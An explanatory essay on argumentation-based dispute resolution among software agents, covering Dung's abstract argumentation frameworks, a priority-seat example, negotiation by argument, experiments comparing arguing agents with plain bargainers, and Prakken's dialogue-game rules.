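# Argumentation dialogues for settling disputes over scarce resources, and the explanations they produce

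## How a dispute over a resource is modelled as arguments that attack each other

An argumentation dialogue lets two parties who want the same thing settle which of them gets it by giving reasons. The idea comes from research on multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies how independent programs, robots and people interact. In this field, an agent is anything that acts for itself and can make and answer claims. One agent claims the resource, the other objects, the first answers the objection, and so on until one of them has no reply left and gives way. Researchers care about the method largely because the arguments both sides state can also serve as an explanation of the decision.

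*Agree to Disagree* (Raymond, Malencia and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two passengers, Belle and Cadence, want the same priority seat on public transport. Cadence says that she should have it. Belle replies that she is older, and Cadence replies that her own health condition is more serious. If both replies are true and both passengers hold that serious illness outranks age, Belle has no further argument and Cadence gets the seat. Cadence is the proponent, the agent that claims the resource, and Belle is the opponent, the agent that resists the claim. Cadence's opening argument, "I should have this seat", is the motion.

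Belle and Cadence are in dispute because they both claim the same seat. Once both have spoken, they may agree on every rule and fact and still be in dispute. The survey *Argumentation-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2004) describes claims on scarce resources as competing when they cannot all be satisfied at once. It defines a resource broadly, as anything someone needs to achieve something, including goods, services, time and money. A radio channel would count, and so would a few seconds of empty road at a junction.

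### Queues, auctions and bargains

There are older and simpler ways to decide who gets a contested resource, and two of them can be compared at a road junction. *Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies* (Santos, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) describes a junction where a controller program grants self-driving cars the right to occupy particular patches of road at particular moments. In the first-come-first-served version, the controller simulates the requesting car's path, checks it against confirmed reservations, and grants or refuses the request. A refused car may try again later. The controller needs the order of the requests and where each car is going, but no information about the passengers. The only explanation it could give a refused passenger is that another car asked earlier. On the bus, a queue would give the seat to whoever reached it first,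 regardless of Cadence's illness.

Vasirani and Ossowski (2014), in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks*, wanted the slots to go to the drivers who value them most. In their auction, each car sends a money bid with its arrival time, speed, lane and turn. The controller collects bids, searches for the compatible set with the highest total value, then confirms those bids and rejects the rest. In simulations, drivers who paid more waited less. At a single junction, average delay was longer than under the queue, and the gap grew with traffic, because the controller was no longer trying to grant as many requests as it could. The auction beat the queue on average travel time only in a simulated network of junctions, resembling Madrid's main roads, where minimum prices rose and fell with demand.

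An auction can be efficient, but every bidder must name a price, and price is a poor measure of need when the sicker passenger is also the poorer one. The losing driver gets a rejection message without a reason, and the only reason anyone could add is that other people offered more.

Designers can add a justification afterwards. *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (Alape Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022), a survey of explanations for auctions, votes and divisions, classifies them partly by whether they appeal to a norm or to the individual's own stake. In one of its examples, three housemates share three rooms at a total rent of three dollars, and each values a different room at three dollars and the others at nothing. Suppose the first pays the whole rent for her room while the other two get theirs free. The division meets the norm of envy-freeness, because she would be no better off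 in either of the free rooms. That justification is correct, but I doubt many people in her position would find it a good one. The survey also reports that explanations often matter most to the participants who like the outcome least, which is a reason to judge a method by the explanation it can offer them.

Agents can also bargain through offers and counter-offers instead of using the price list. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) had two language-model agents bargain over the diesel generators and batteries of a simulated power grid. The agent responsible for cost had a target of 0.6 megawatts from the generators and 0.34 from the batteries. The agent responsible for resilience had a target of leaving the generators unused and charging the batteries. Neither revealed its objective to the other. In a trial picked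 at random from twenty, they agreed after five rounds to use no diesel and to draw about 0.24 megawatts in total from the batteries.

This works because megawatts can be divided, whereas a seat cannot, although Belle and Cadence could split the journey. A bargainer has to be able to compare any two offers, and it learns little about the other side beyond how far that side will move. The agents in this experiment could attach written justifications to their offers, but they agreed when their numbers matched, and no rule determined which justifications defeated others.

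Rahwan and colleagues see the exchange of offers without reasons as a general weakness of conventional negotiation. They describe a trade union that rejects a pension plan. Management responds with a different pension plan, although the union wanted shorter hours. A one-sentence explanation would have saved the effort. Conventional methods also treat each side's preferences as fixed before negotiation starts, so neither side can change the other's mind by supplying a fact.

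Settling the dispute by reasons requires more than any of these methods. The agents need common rules about which reason beats which, facts about each other, and a way to check those facts. Rahwan and colleagues concede that such systems are typically more complex than the alternatives. Belle has to disclose something about her age, and Cadence something about her health. In return, Belle learns exactly what defeated her claim. A queue may well be the better choice for a junction handling thousands of cars an hour. Reasons are worth the added complexity where the loser is likely to ask why and "you were second" or "you were outbid" would not be an adequate answer.

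### Dung's framework

Almost all the work on disputes of this kind builds on the mathematical theory in Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. The paper set out to give an exact account of the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". Its theory ignores the content of arguments. It treats each argument as a point in a network and records only which arguments attack which.

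An argumentation framework is a pair AF = (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R ⊆ A × A is the attack relation, with (x, y) ∈ R meaning that x attacks y. It can be drawn as a directed graph with a node for each argument and an arrow for each attack. In the bus example, let c be Cadence's claim to the seat, let a be Belle's argument from age, and let h be Cadence's argument from health. Then A = {c, a, h} and R = {(a, c), (h, a)}, so Belle's argument from age attacks Cadence's claim, and Cadence's argument from health attacks Belle's argument.

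A set of arguments S defends an argument x if, for every argument that attacks x, some argument in S attacks that attacker. In symbols, for every y with (y, x) ∈ R there is some z ∈ S with (z, y) ∈ R. Dung calls x "acceptable with respect to" S, while Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin (2011) prefer "defends" in their tutorial *An introduction to argumentation semantics*. In the bus example, {h} defends c because the only attacker of c is a, and h attacks a.

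A set S is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member, meaning there are no x, y ∈ S with (x, y) ∈ R. It is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. Dung defines the function F(S) = {x ∈ A : S defends x}, so a conflict-free set S is admissible exactly when S ⊆ F(S). Loosely, an admissible set is a position that someone could hold in a debate without contradicting themselves or leaving an objection unanswered. The empty set is always admissible because it has no members that could conflict or need defending.

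A semantics is a rule that determines which admissible sets count as the result of the dispute. These sets are called its extensions. Dung proposed several semantics, two of which matter most here.

The grounded extension is the cautious one. For a finite graph, it can be built by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks and repeatedly adding those the current set defends, until there are none left to add. This amounts to computing F(∅), F(F(∅)) and so on until the set stops changing. That set is the least fixed point of F, the smallest S with F(S) = S. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension.

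A preferred extension is an admissible set that no other admissible set strictly contains. Every framework has at least one preferred extension and may have many, and each of them contains the grounded extension.

An argument is sceptically accepted under a given semantics if it belongs to every extension under that semantics, and credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one. The two notions coincide under the grounded semantics because there is only one extension.

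### Working out who gets the seat

Nothing attacks h, so F(∅) = {h}. The only attacker of c is a, and h attacks a, so F({h}) = {h, c}. Argument a is never included, because nothing attacks its attacker, h. Applying F again gives {h, c}, so the procedure stops. The grounded extension is {h, c}, which means that the health argument and Cadence's claim are both accepted.

With three arguments there are only eight sets to try, so the preferred extension is easy to find by checking them all.

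| Set | Conflict-free | Defends its members | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | yes | yes | yes |
| {c} | yes | no, it has no answer to a | no |
| {a} | yes | no, it has no answer to h | no |
| {h} | yes | yes | yes |
| {c, a} | no | no | no |
| {a, h} | no | yes for h, no for a | no |
| {c, h} | yes | yes | yes |
| {c, a, h} | no | yes for h and c, no for a | no |

The largest admissible set is {c, h}, so it is the only preferred extension and both its members are sceptically accepted. The two semantics agree, as they do on any finite graph without cycles.

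If the conversation had ended with Belle's answer, the graph would hold only c and a, with a attacking c. The grounded extension would be {a}, and Belle would keep Cadence out of the seat. Adding h removes a from the extension and brings c back, an effect called reinstatement. New information can therefore overturn an earlier conclusion, which is what "nonmonotonic" in Dung's title refers to.

The chain of two attacks simplifies the original. In the graph that Raymond and colleagues draw, health attacks Cadence's claim directly as well as attacking age, so R = {(a, c), (h, c), (h, a)}. The same procedure applied to that graph returns {h} alone. Cadence's claim is now out, since h attacks it and nothing attacks h. Taken literally, this means that Cadence loses the seat because of Cadence's illness.

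The arithmetic is right, but the graph does not record who is speaking. The extra arrow covers the case where the opponent, Belle, is the sicker passenger. She could then answer the motion immediately with her health, and she would deserve to win. When Cadence is the one who is ill, her illness is a further reason for her claim, so the arrow should be removed. Raymond and colleagues make this point and allow attacks only between adversaries. This mistake is easy to build into a system, and a person reading the graph on paper would probably never notice it.

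### When the reasons are evenly matched

In a variant of this example, Cadence has a bad knee, Belle has a bad back, and the rules they share do not rank the two complaints. Argument k is "Cadence should have the seat because of her knee", and argument b is "Belle should have the seat because of her back". Each attacks the other, so R = {(k, b), (b, k)}.

Both arguments are attacked, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. The admissible sets are ∅, {k} and {b}, because each argument defends itself by attacking its attacker. The preferred extensions are {k} and {b}, so both arguments are credulously accepted and neither is sceptically accepted. Dung's example of this graph is the Nixon diamond, a standard puzzle in which Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker and not a pacifist because he is a Republican.

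The choice between grounded and preferred semantics hardly affects who gets the seat. The grounded semantics accepts neither claim and the preferred semantics gives two defensible answers, so either way something else, perhaps a coin or a queue, has to decide. The choice matters more for what follows from the dispute. Suppose a bag is lying on the seat. Let s be "the bag may stay, since nobody should have the seat", and m be "the owner must move the bag". Both k and b attack s, and s attacks m. The grounded extension is still empty, so it doesn't settle whether the bag must move. The preferred extensions are {k, m} and {b, m}. Since m is in both, it is sceptically accepted under the preferred semantics, and the bag must move whoever gets the seat. Baroni and colleagues present this graph as the case of "floating" acceptance.

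A further argument can also break the tie. Dung's paper opens with officials of two countries at war, whose arguments attack each other because each blames the other's government for blocking talks by refusing to recognise his own. One official then adds that the other government is a terrorist government. This new argument justifies his own side's refusal and attacks his rival's argument, which does not attack it back. Both of his arguments now belong to the grounded extension. In the bus example, Cadence might break the tie by pointing out that Belle's back pain is an old story and that Belle has just run for the bus.

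Loops of odd length are worse. Suppose a badly drafted code says that illness beats age, age beats pregnancy and pregnancy beats illness, and that three passengers each invoke one of these. Each argument attacks one rival and has no defence against the other, so the only admissible set is empty, and the preferred semantics, like the grounded one, accepts none of the arguments. Whoever writes the priority rules must either prevent such loops or decide in advance how to resolve them.

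Baroni and colleagues decline to name a best semantics, and suggest that the question may be badly posed because different settings call for different ones. For deciding who gets a contested resource, I lean towards the grounded extension, because it never includes an argument that is defended only by itself. However, it will sometimes leave the resource unallocated.

Dung's model omits, among other things, how strong an argument is and whether it is true, but engineers still build on it. *ArgRE* (2026), a system in which software agents argue over the requirements for a program, uses his framework as its formal core on the grounds that proposals, critiques and refinements can all be treated as attacks. For disputes over resources, the most important addition to the model is a shared set of priorities. In *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction*, Raymond, Gunes and Prorok (2019)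 use the term "culture" for an attack graph that all the agents share.

### Outcome and explanation

The calculations above used the whole graph, but Belle and Cadence do not have all of it in view. They take turns under set rules, stating one argument at a time, and each chooses what to say and what to hold back. The dialogue may therefore reach the wrong outcome, with a winner who would have lost if every true and relevant argument had been stated. For example, if Belle has a more serious illness than Cadence but would rather not mention it on a crowded bus, she loses a seat that the shared rules would give her.

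Belle can see from the transcript's three short statements why her age was not enough, which she could not learn from a rejection message. She cannot see why illness should outrank age, because the arrows encode that priority and nobody in the dialogue argues for it. An explanation also does not have to change her mind. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a foreword written for the 25th anniversary of Dung's paper of the same title, distinguishes accepting a decision from believing it. For example, a person may abide by a supreme court ruling while thinking it wrong. Belle may likewise give up the seat while thinking the decision wrong, and she will have good reason to think so if she has kept her own illness to herself.

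## Negotiating by argument, 1996 to 2009

Belle and Cadence can settle their dispute because they share a ranking of reasons, which the arguing agents of the 1990s lacked. Those agents bargained over tools, services and each other's time, and gave reasons to reach a bargain more easily. Katia Sycara's Persuader, a 1980s program for labour disputes, had already combined bargaining with argument, but a central arbitrator handled the disagreements. *Negotiation through argumentation* (Parsons and Jennings, 1996) dropped the arbitrator and had the agents argue directly. *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing* (Parsons, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) then developed the idea in full.

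### Proposals and the reasons behind them

A negotiation in their model opens with a proposal, which is a possible solution to the agents' problem. Agent a might propose that agent b provide service X, or offer service Y in exchange for X. Agent b can respond with a critique, either accepting the proposal or saying what it dislikes, such as "I don't want service Y". It can also make a counter-proposal that suits it better, such as X in exchange for Z.

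Either agent may attach an explanation to any of these messages. Agent b might say that it wants Z because providing X would cost it as much as Z is worth. Meta-information is anything that helps the other agent direct its search for a better proposal. If b says it prefers Z to W, a knows what to offer, even though b has made no proposal. Explanations also help in this way, so Parsons and colleagues count them as meta-information.

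A diagram sets out the rules of the exchange, with numbered states for the stages of a negotiation and arrows for the messages that move it between them. Agent a's first proposal moves the negotiation from state 0 to state 1. Agent b can then accept, withdraw, send a critique (state 2) or make a counter-proposal (state 3). Agent a may also send a second proposal without waiting for an answer. From states 2 and 3, either agent can make a new proposal, and the other can respond in the same ways. The negotiation ends when either agent accepts or withdraws. Either agent may also send meta-information at any time after the opening proposal.

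The diagram specifies which messages are legal, but it does not guarantee that the agents will agree. Each message has room for an explanation, which the sender may leave out. Parsons and colleagues suggest that agents who give explanations will be more likely to agree, and will agree sooner, because the more b reveals about what is wrong with a proposal, the fewer hopeless proposals a will make. They did not test this, and they accept that an agent may withhold its reasons where disclosure would harm it.

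### Two agents and one nail

Dung's theory takes the attacks between arguments as given. Parsons and colleagues wanted agents that could work out the attacks for themselves, so they defined an argument as a pair (φ, P), where φ is a conclusion and P, its grounds, is the chain of steps that leads to it. The grounds include the rules of inference, because two agents may reason by different rules and one might otherwise be unable to reconstruct the other's proof. One argument rebuts another if their conclusions clash, and undercuts it if the first one's conclusion clashes with a step in the other's grounds.

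Two agents come into conflict if they intend incompatible things, or if one intends to change what the other believes, desires or intends. For example, I(a, φ), which means that agent a intends φ, attacks I(b, ¬φ). If a merely believes something that b disbelieves, neither has a reason to object.

Each agent sorts the arguments it can build into five classes. A1 contains all of them, A2 those that do not contradict themselves, A3 those whose conclusions no argument rebuts, A4 those that no argument undercuts, and A5 those that rest on logic alone. Each class is a subset of the one before it, so an argument in a higher class has fewer weaknesses. An agent accepts a proposal in A4 or A5. If the proposal reaches only A2 or A3, the agents look for another way to the same goal, and if it reaches only A1, they start again.

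The worked example concerns two home-improvement agents.

| | Agent a | Agent b |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to hang | a picture | a mirror |
| Has | picture, hammer, screw, screwdriver | mirror, nail |
| Knows how to hang | pictures, with a hammer and nail; mirrors, with a screw and screwdriver | mirrors, with a hammer and nail |

Agent a finds that it lacks a nail and believes that b has one. It builds an argument that b should give it the nail, based partly on its own intention and the method for hanging pictures. It finds no counterargument, so it places the argument in class A4 and sends b every step of it.

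Agent b knows only one way to hang a mirror, which requires the nail. It also knows that an agent no longer has something after giving it away. It concludes that it intends to keep the nail, which rebuts a's request. Since each argument now has a rebuttal, both drop to class A2. Agent b prefers its own argument, because accepting a's would leave it unable to hang the mirror, and sends that argument back as a critique.

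From the critique, a learns that b wants the nail to hang a mirror. A bare refusal would have left a with no idea what to try next. Agent a has no plans to hang a mirror, so it does not need its screw and screwdriver, and its rules incline it to give away things it does not need when asked. It also knows that a mirror can be hung with a screw and screwdriver. It therefore argues that b does not need to keep the nail.

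Agent b's case depended on the planning rule that an agent must adopt the means to an intention when there is only one way to achieve it. Since b believes what a tells it, it now knows two ways, and the rule no longer applies. Its argument for keeping the nail fails, and a's original request returns to A4. Agent a gets the nail, b asks for the screw and screwdriver, and both can hang what they wanted to.

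Agent b needed the nail only because it knew a single way to hang a mirror, and the argument settled the dispute by giving it another. The argument did not establish that a deserved the nail more, and the model does not rank pictures above mirrors. Parsons and Jennings describe this kind of conflict, in which an agent may have no objection to any step of the other's plan and still refuse because the plan uses up something it needs. If a had not owned a screw, both arguments would have stayed in A2 and b would presumably have kept its nail.

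The agreement also depends on generous assumptions. Agent b believes everything it hears, and agent a gives away whatever it does not need. Parsons and colleagues add that a would not have found its final suggestion if they had linked its beliefs, desires and intentions by different rules. Agent b has no hammer, so its original plan depended on borrowing a's. A less accommodating agent a could have pointed this out and demanded the nail in exchange for the hammer.

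### Threats, promises and appeals

In *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998) define an argument as a message meant to change the listener's intentions. They formalised six types for their agents to use, all of which researchers on human negotiation consider persuasive. An agent can threaten the listener, promise it a reward, remind it of a past promise, point out that the listener has done something similar before, cite another agent that did so without harm, or show that compliance serves the listener's own interest.

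Many of their examples involve robots prospecting for minerals on Mars. One robot has to dig in poor light and wants to use another robot's high-resolution camera. The owner refuses because helping would take time from its own digging. The first robot can threaten to smash the camera's lens. It can also promise to use its skilled fingers to separate the owner's samples from the debris, so the owner has less to carry.

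A threat is worth making only if the threatened action is within the agent's power, would damage a goal that the listener values more than the one for which it refused, and is credible to the listener. In the test that Kraus and colleagues formalise, the listener believes a threat if the threatener's gain from compliance matters more than its loss from carrying out the threat. A threatener has no reputation to protect with a listener that forgets every encounter, so threatening such a listener is pointless unless the punishment has been arranged in advance.

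In another of their cases, a labour union wants a wage increase from 1 December. The management asks it to drop the demand and threatens to lay off employees if it does not. The union cares more about jobs than about wages, and believes the management cares about saving money and not about jobs. It drops the demand, though it may still want the increase.

The appeal to self-interest is more like the argument about the nail. Two robots plan to dig at the same site on Tuesday, where they would wreck each other's work. The first proposes that it dig in the morning and the second in the evening. The second refuses because half a day yields less than a whole one. The first then points out that if both dig all day, neither will get much of anything. The second robot had overlooked this, and it would still be a good reason the next day. A robot that lends its camera to save its lens can also explain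 what happened, but the explanation does not show that the borrower ought to have had the camera.

Parsons and Jennings regarded such differences as a matter of configuration. They argued that agents that lie and threaten would need different rules in their knowledge bases but could use the same machinery for building and exchanging arguments. This is plausible as engineering, but it means that the machinery does not filter out bad reasons, so anyone who wants the arguments to serve also as an explanation has to decide which kinds to allow.

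### Disputing the reason for a refusal

A buyer may refuse an offer because of a mistaken belief. Rahwan and colleagues mention a car buyer whose false belief that a brand is safer leads them to favour it, so the buyer's preferences do not reflect what they would gain. *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation*, by van Veenen and Prakken, gives the seller a way to argue about such a refusal.

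They started from a simple protocol in which agents can request, offer, accept, reject and withdraw. Paul asks Olga for a car. She offers a Peugeot for 10,000, and he rejects it. She offers a Renault with a stereo for 8,000, and he rejects that too. She then offers an Audi for 10,000, and he accepts. The exchange takes seven moves, and Olga never learns that Paul objects to French cars.

The new protocol adds one move, which lets Olga ask why Paul rejected an offer. Unless he withdraws, Paul must then claim that he should not have this car at this price, and the negotiation pauses while they argue about it. Either of them can ask for a reason, give an argument, concede a point or retract one. Paul says that a Peugeot is French and that French cars are unsafe, and cites a car magazine called *mycar* as an expert source. Olga replies that the magazine is German and that German car magazines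 are usually biased against French cars. Paul concedes both points but answers that *mycar* has a very high reputation, and that magazines with a high reputation are not usually biased. Olga asks why he thinks its reputation is high. He has no answer, and he retracts his objection to French cars and then his original claim.

Whether Paul's claim holds at any point in the dispute depends on which moves still lack an adequate answer. The result limits the bargaining, because every later offer must be consistent with the commitments both sides have made in argument. If Olga had conceded that Paul did not want a French car, the protocol would have barred her from offering the Renault. Since Paul has retracted his claim, she may offer another French car, perhaps even the Peugeot at a lower price, and he may still turn it down.

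The rules refer only to what the agents have said, so an outsider who knows nothing about the agents' beliefs can check whether they have followed the rules. This is an advantage over models like the one in the nail example, where the result depends on each agent's internal rules.

Van Veenen and Prakken also prove that, for any given deal, the longest possible negotiation ending in it is never longer under the new protocol, and is sometimes shorter, because the arguments can only rule offers out. However, the proof counts only negotiation moves such as offers and rejections. In their example, the argument about French cars takes another fourteen moves, and Olga still has not sold a car when it ends. They do not guarantee that an argument will end, since one side can keep challenging the other's premises. They defend this as realistic, because people may consult others or look things up during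 a dispute.

### Trading and justifying a claim by rule

All the agents described so far are trading. Rahwan and colleagues define negotiation as an attempt, by agents with conflicting interests and a desire to cooperate, to reach a mutually acceptable agreement on the division of scarce resources. Either side may refuse, and a reason succeeds when it turns a refusal into consent. A threat can therefore count as an argument, a term Rahwan and colleagues apply to any information that may justify an agent's own stance or influence the other's.

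On the bus, Cadence justifies her claim by a rule that Belle already accepts. She does not have to offer Belle anything or find out what Belle would settle for. Parsons and colleagues borrow their classification of dialogues from the argumentation theorists Walton and Krabbe, who similarly distinguish negotiation, which starts from a conflict of interests, from persuasion, which starts from a conflict of opinions. Parsons and colleagues find elements of both in the exchange about the nail.

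Trading needs no prior agreement about priorities, and it can bring in things other than the disputed resource. In an example from Rahwan and colleagues, an employee asks for a salary increase, and the manager offers shorter working hours instead. A rule that ranks passengers, by contrast, can only determine who gets the seat. But the result of a trade depends on what each side has to give. Agent a got the nail because it had a spare screw, and an agent with an equally good picture and no screw might not have got it. A record of the messages would explain why the two agents settled, but it would not show that either had the better claim. The same is true when language models do the bargaining, as in the simulated power grid.

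Kraus and colleagues leave appeals to universal principles out of their six types of argument because they see no point in talking about fairness to a self-motivated agent. They suggest that such appeals might work among cooperative agents that share a designer or belong to the same organisation. An appeal to fairness therefore needs an audience that already accepts some common standard.

### Thirty agents with obligations to each other

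Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues (2009), in *Dialogue games that agents play within a society*, combine the two methods. Their agents bargain and also hold roles that give them rights over one another. In the running example, a doctoral student, Andy, has time to write only one of two papers and chooses the conference paper. His supervisor, Ben, wants the journal paper. Ben argues that Andy has an obligation to his supervisor to write the journal paper, and Andy answers that he also has an obligation to write the conference paper. Ben says, without arguing for it, that the journal paper ranks higher, and Andy takes his word and changes his plan. The scarce resource is Andy's time, and Ben gets it by appealing to a right and a ranking.

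The simulation turns this into a labour market. Each of its 30 agents has 20 to 30 jobs to complete. Each job has a set time slot, requires one of three skills at some minimum level, and earns its owner a reward that averages £1,000. Owners have to hire other agents, who can do only one job at a time, so they compete for the time of capable workers. An owner starts bidding at £1 and stops just short of the job's reward. A worker with a free slot will do a job only for a gain of more than £1,000.

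An owner has a right over a worker whose role obliges it to serve that owner. If the worker refuses a job, it must pay the owner a set penalty, so it adds the penalty to the owner's bid when deciding whether the job is worthwhile. The penalties matter because rewards follow a bell curve around £1,000, and about half of the jobs earn too little for any bid to attract an unoccupied worker, so their owners need a right over a worker to get them done.

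Karunatillake and colleagues created disputes by hiding from none to all of the role assignments from the agents. A worker might then refuse a job without realising that it owed the work, and pay no penalty. An owner that expected £100 and received nothing could tell that one of them was mistaken. The baseline agents accepted whatever payment they received, while the arguing agents compared justifications whenever the payment fell short and corrected whichever agent was wrong about the roles. The researchers ran each setting 30 times and recorded the agents' total earnings and the number of messages they sent.

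Arguing helped when knowledge was imperfect. Both groups earned less as more information was hidden, but the arguing agents' earnings fell more slowly. With 40 per cent of the information missing at the start, the arguing agents knew about 90 per cent of it by the end, while the baseline agents learned nothing. Arguing agents also sent fewer messages, since one exchange about who holds which role could prevent many later refusals. With half the information missing, the baseline agents exchanged 335,424 negotiation messages on average and the arguing agents 294,322, about 12 per cent fewer, while the arguments added only 0.2 per cent.

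The two groups did equally well when nothing was hidden, because there was nothing to correct. They also did equally well when everything was hidden, because no owner knew that anyone owed it a penalty, so none complained.

The advantage of arguing shrank as resources became more plentiful. Here "resources" means rights over other agents, which the researchers made more abundant by raising the number of roles from 3 to 20. At the high end of that range, arguing brought significant gains only when 80 to 90 per cent of the information was missing, because an agent with many rights could overlook one and use another. The experiment did not vary the supply of workers' time, so it does not show what happens when the disputed resource itself is more plentiful. The team reports that an earlier study of its own also found arguing most helpful when resources were scarce.

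The timing of the argument changed the number of messages, but earnings stayed much the same. In the first version, the agents argued only about the penalty, after bargaining had failed. In the second, they asked for the reason after the last rejected bid, and in the third, after the first rejected bid. The first version took the most messages and the third took the fewest. Asking saves messages because a worker that lacks the skill says so, and the owner stops asking it for similar work. A worker that wants more money names its price, and the owner can offer that price straight away. Some of this saving must come from the owners' crude bidding, since an owner that starts at £1 and climbs towards a price above £1,000 can skip many bids by asking.

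The best results came when agents could also negotiate over the rights themselves. An owner with too little money for a job could ask a worker to accept a higher penalty for refusing it, in return for a lower penalty on another right. Agents that could not do this completed 61.5 per cent of their jobs, compared with 69.4 per cent for those that could give up rights useless to them in the same time slot and 71.9 per cent for those that could give up rights attached to less important future jobs. The number of messages also fell from 112,164, by 10.1 per cent and 13.8 per cent respectively. Such trading makes sense in a market where half of the jobs depend on penalties, but it would be strange for priority seats because it would let passengers sell their priority.

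### Arguments against offers alone

In a smaller experiment, *Argumentation- vs. Proposal-based Negotiation*, by Först, Rettinger and Nickles, compared argument with ordinary bargaining more directly. In its two-player production game, both players receive random resources of two types each round, which join the back of a queue. They must then feed a fixed number from the front of the queue into a production unit. A full stack of one type earns a reward, but a piece of the wrong type ruins whatever is already in the unit. The players can avoid some of this waste by giving each other resources, and they negotiate over which ones.

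Game theory provided a benchmark. In one version of the game, a trusted mediator sees both players' resources and preferences and imposes the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal o that maximises (u₁(o) − u₁(d)) × (u₂(o) − u₂(d)). Here u₁ and u₂ measure how much each player values an outcome, and d is the outcome without a deal. No other deal can make one player better off without making the other worse off. But the mediator needs complete information, which the players do not have.

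In the other two versions the players negotiated for themselves. Both kinds of player worked through their possible deals from best to worst. One kind could only make, accept and reject offers, while the other could also give a justification, such as "I cannot give you six white pieces, because I have only four", or a critique, such as "I do not want four white pieces at all". Each such statement rules out every deal that contains the impossible or unwanted transfer. Each version ran for ten games of ten rounds, with identical sequences of resources.

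| | Offers only | Offers and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement, out of 100 | 66 | 79 |
| Average number of steps | 76 | 39 |
| Average amount of communication, in statements about who gives what | 113.12 | 44.01 |

Players guided by the mediator earned the most, arguing players came second and players limited to offers came last. Först and colleagues also recorded how the set of deals still under consideration shrank. After ten steps, players without arguments still had more than 80 per cent of their original possibilities, and arguing players had fewer than 20 per cent. Parsons and colleagues had explained their untested claim by saying that a reason for refusing one offer rules out many others, and this result supports that explanation.

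The arguments here are of a narrow kind, though. The players are honest and believe each other, so nobody disputes a reason. Their arguments can only rule out deals, whereas the decisive argument in the nail example added a plan that b had not known about. Först and colleagues measured the value of telling the other side your constraints. The measurement is useful, but stating constraints is quite different from quarrelling as Paul and Olga do about a car magazine.

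### What the simulations can and cannot show

In a simulation, researchers can add or remove arguments while keeping everything else the same. Först and colleagues could give all three kinds of player the same luck, which no study of human bargainers could do. Karunatillake and colleagues found the conditions under which arguing makes no difference, including total ignorance, which hardly anyone would have expected from the theory alone. When they deliberately made the check on disputed facts fail to reach a verdict 80 per cent of the time, the arguing agents still earned more than the baseline agents.

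The size of the savings is less informative, because it depends on which agents are used for comparison. In both experiments the agents without arguments bargained naively, either raising the price in small steps or working down a list. A bargainer that drew conclusions from a pattern of refusals would waste fewer messages, which would presumably narrow the gap.

Counting messages also leaves out the time agents spend building arguments. Parsons and colleagues note that this time can grow only in proportion to the size of the vocabulary if the agents use a restricted logic, but that the problem is NP-complete in full propositional logic, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Kraus and colleagues, who built a working negotiation program, found communication much quicker than computation in their setting, and had their agents send one argument at a time partly for that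 reason. In such a setting, a method that halves the number of messages may still be slower.

The simulations also leave out the problem of establishing what is true. Karunatillake and colleagues assume that agents do not deceive each other, and a built-in check decides whether a disputed premise is valid. Real disputants have to work out whether a premise is valid for themselves, and may fail. Neither experiment includes a person who loses out and wants to know why, so neither tests whether the arguments work as explanations. Total earnings do not show whether a worker's time went to the owner with the best claim to it.

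One variant relaxed the assumption that agents are open with each other. As Andy's supervisor, Ben may have one right over him and two costly obligations to him. If Andy does not know that Ben is his supervisor, Ben may do better to say nothing. Karunatillake and colleagues programmed their agents to make this calculation before revealing anything. The society then earned slightly less and sent more messages, and the difference was largest when 70 to 90 per cent of the information was missing at the start. Much of it was still missing at the end. The published figures are totals for all 30 agents, so they do not show whether the agents that stayed silent gained from it.

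## Dialogue games and what winning one proves, 1999 to 2005

In the labour-market simulation by Karunatillake and colleagues, a built-in check decided which side of an argument was right. Belle and Cadence have no such check on the bus. To settle who gets the seat by talking, they need rules for who speaks when, which replies count and when someone has won. Researchers call such a set of rules a dialogue game. McBurney and Parsons (2009), in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, trace the study of these games back at least to Aristotle. They add that the games are useful in software because a program that may say anything at any turn has too many options to search.

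### Persuasion about a scarce resource

Walton and Krabbe's classification sorts dialogues by what the participants know at the start, what each wants and what they want together. Besides persuasion and negotiation, it has four types. In an inquiry, the participants work together on a question none of them can answer alone. In deliberation, they decide together what to do. In information-seeking, one participant questions another who probably knows the answer. A quarrel is a substitute for a fight.

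Belle and Cadence's dispute over a seat is a persuasion dialogue with a resource as its stake, because the only open question is whether Cadence's claim holds under the ranking they share. It looks like a negotiation because the seat is scarce, but unlike a negotiation, it can end with Belle unable to answer Cadence and unhappy with the outcome.

McBurney and Parsons point out that most real conversations mix dialogue types. A shopper may ask for information, then listen to a sales pitch, then haggle. Van Veenen and Prakken's protocol embeds a persuasion dialogue in a negotiation, as when the parties argue about French cars in the middle of a sale. McBurney and Parsons also object to talk of a dialogue's goal, because only the participants have goals, and these may conflict with the conversation's apparent purpose. Someone may enter a negotiation to delay a deal. Belle may argue only to keep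 the seat until her stop, and the rules have to allow for that.

### Moves, replies, commitments and an ending

In *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, Prakken (2005) defines a game in which every move after the first replies to one earlier move by the other player. A reply either attacks that move or surrenders to it.

| Move | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it |
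|---|---|---|
| Claim something | Ask why | Concede the claim |
| Ask why | Give an argument | Retract the claim |
| Give an argument | Ask why about a premise, or give an argument that defeats it | Concede a premise or the conclusion |
| Concede or retract | None | None |

A move can also change what its speaker is committed to. Commitments are public standpoints that a player must defend if someone challenges them. They need not match the player's beliefs, as in Prakken's example of a guilty suspect who pleads innocence. If Cadence argues that she should have the seat because she is ill and illness outranks age, she becomes committed to the conclusion and to both premises. A concession adds a commitment, a retraction removes one, and a question leaves the speaker's commitments unchanged.

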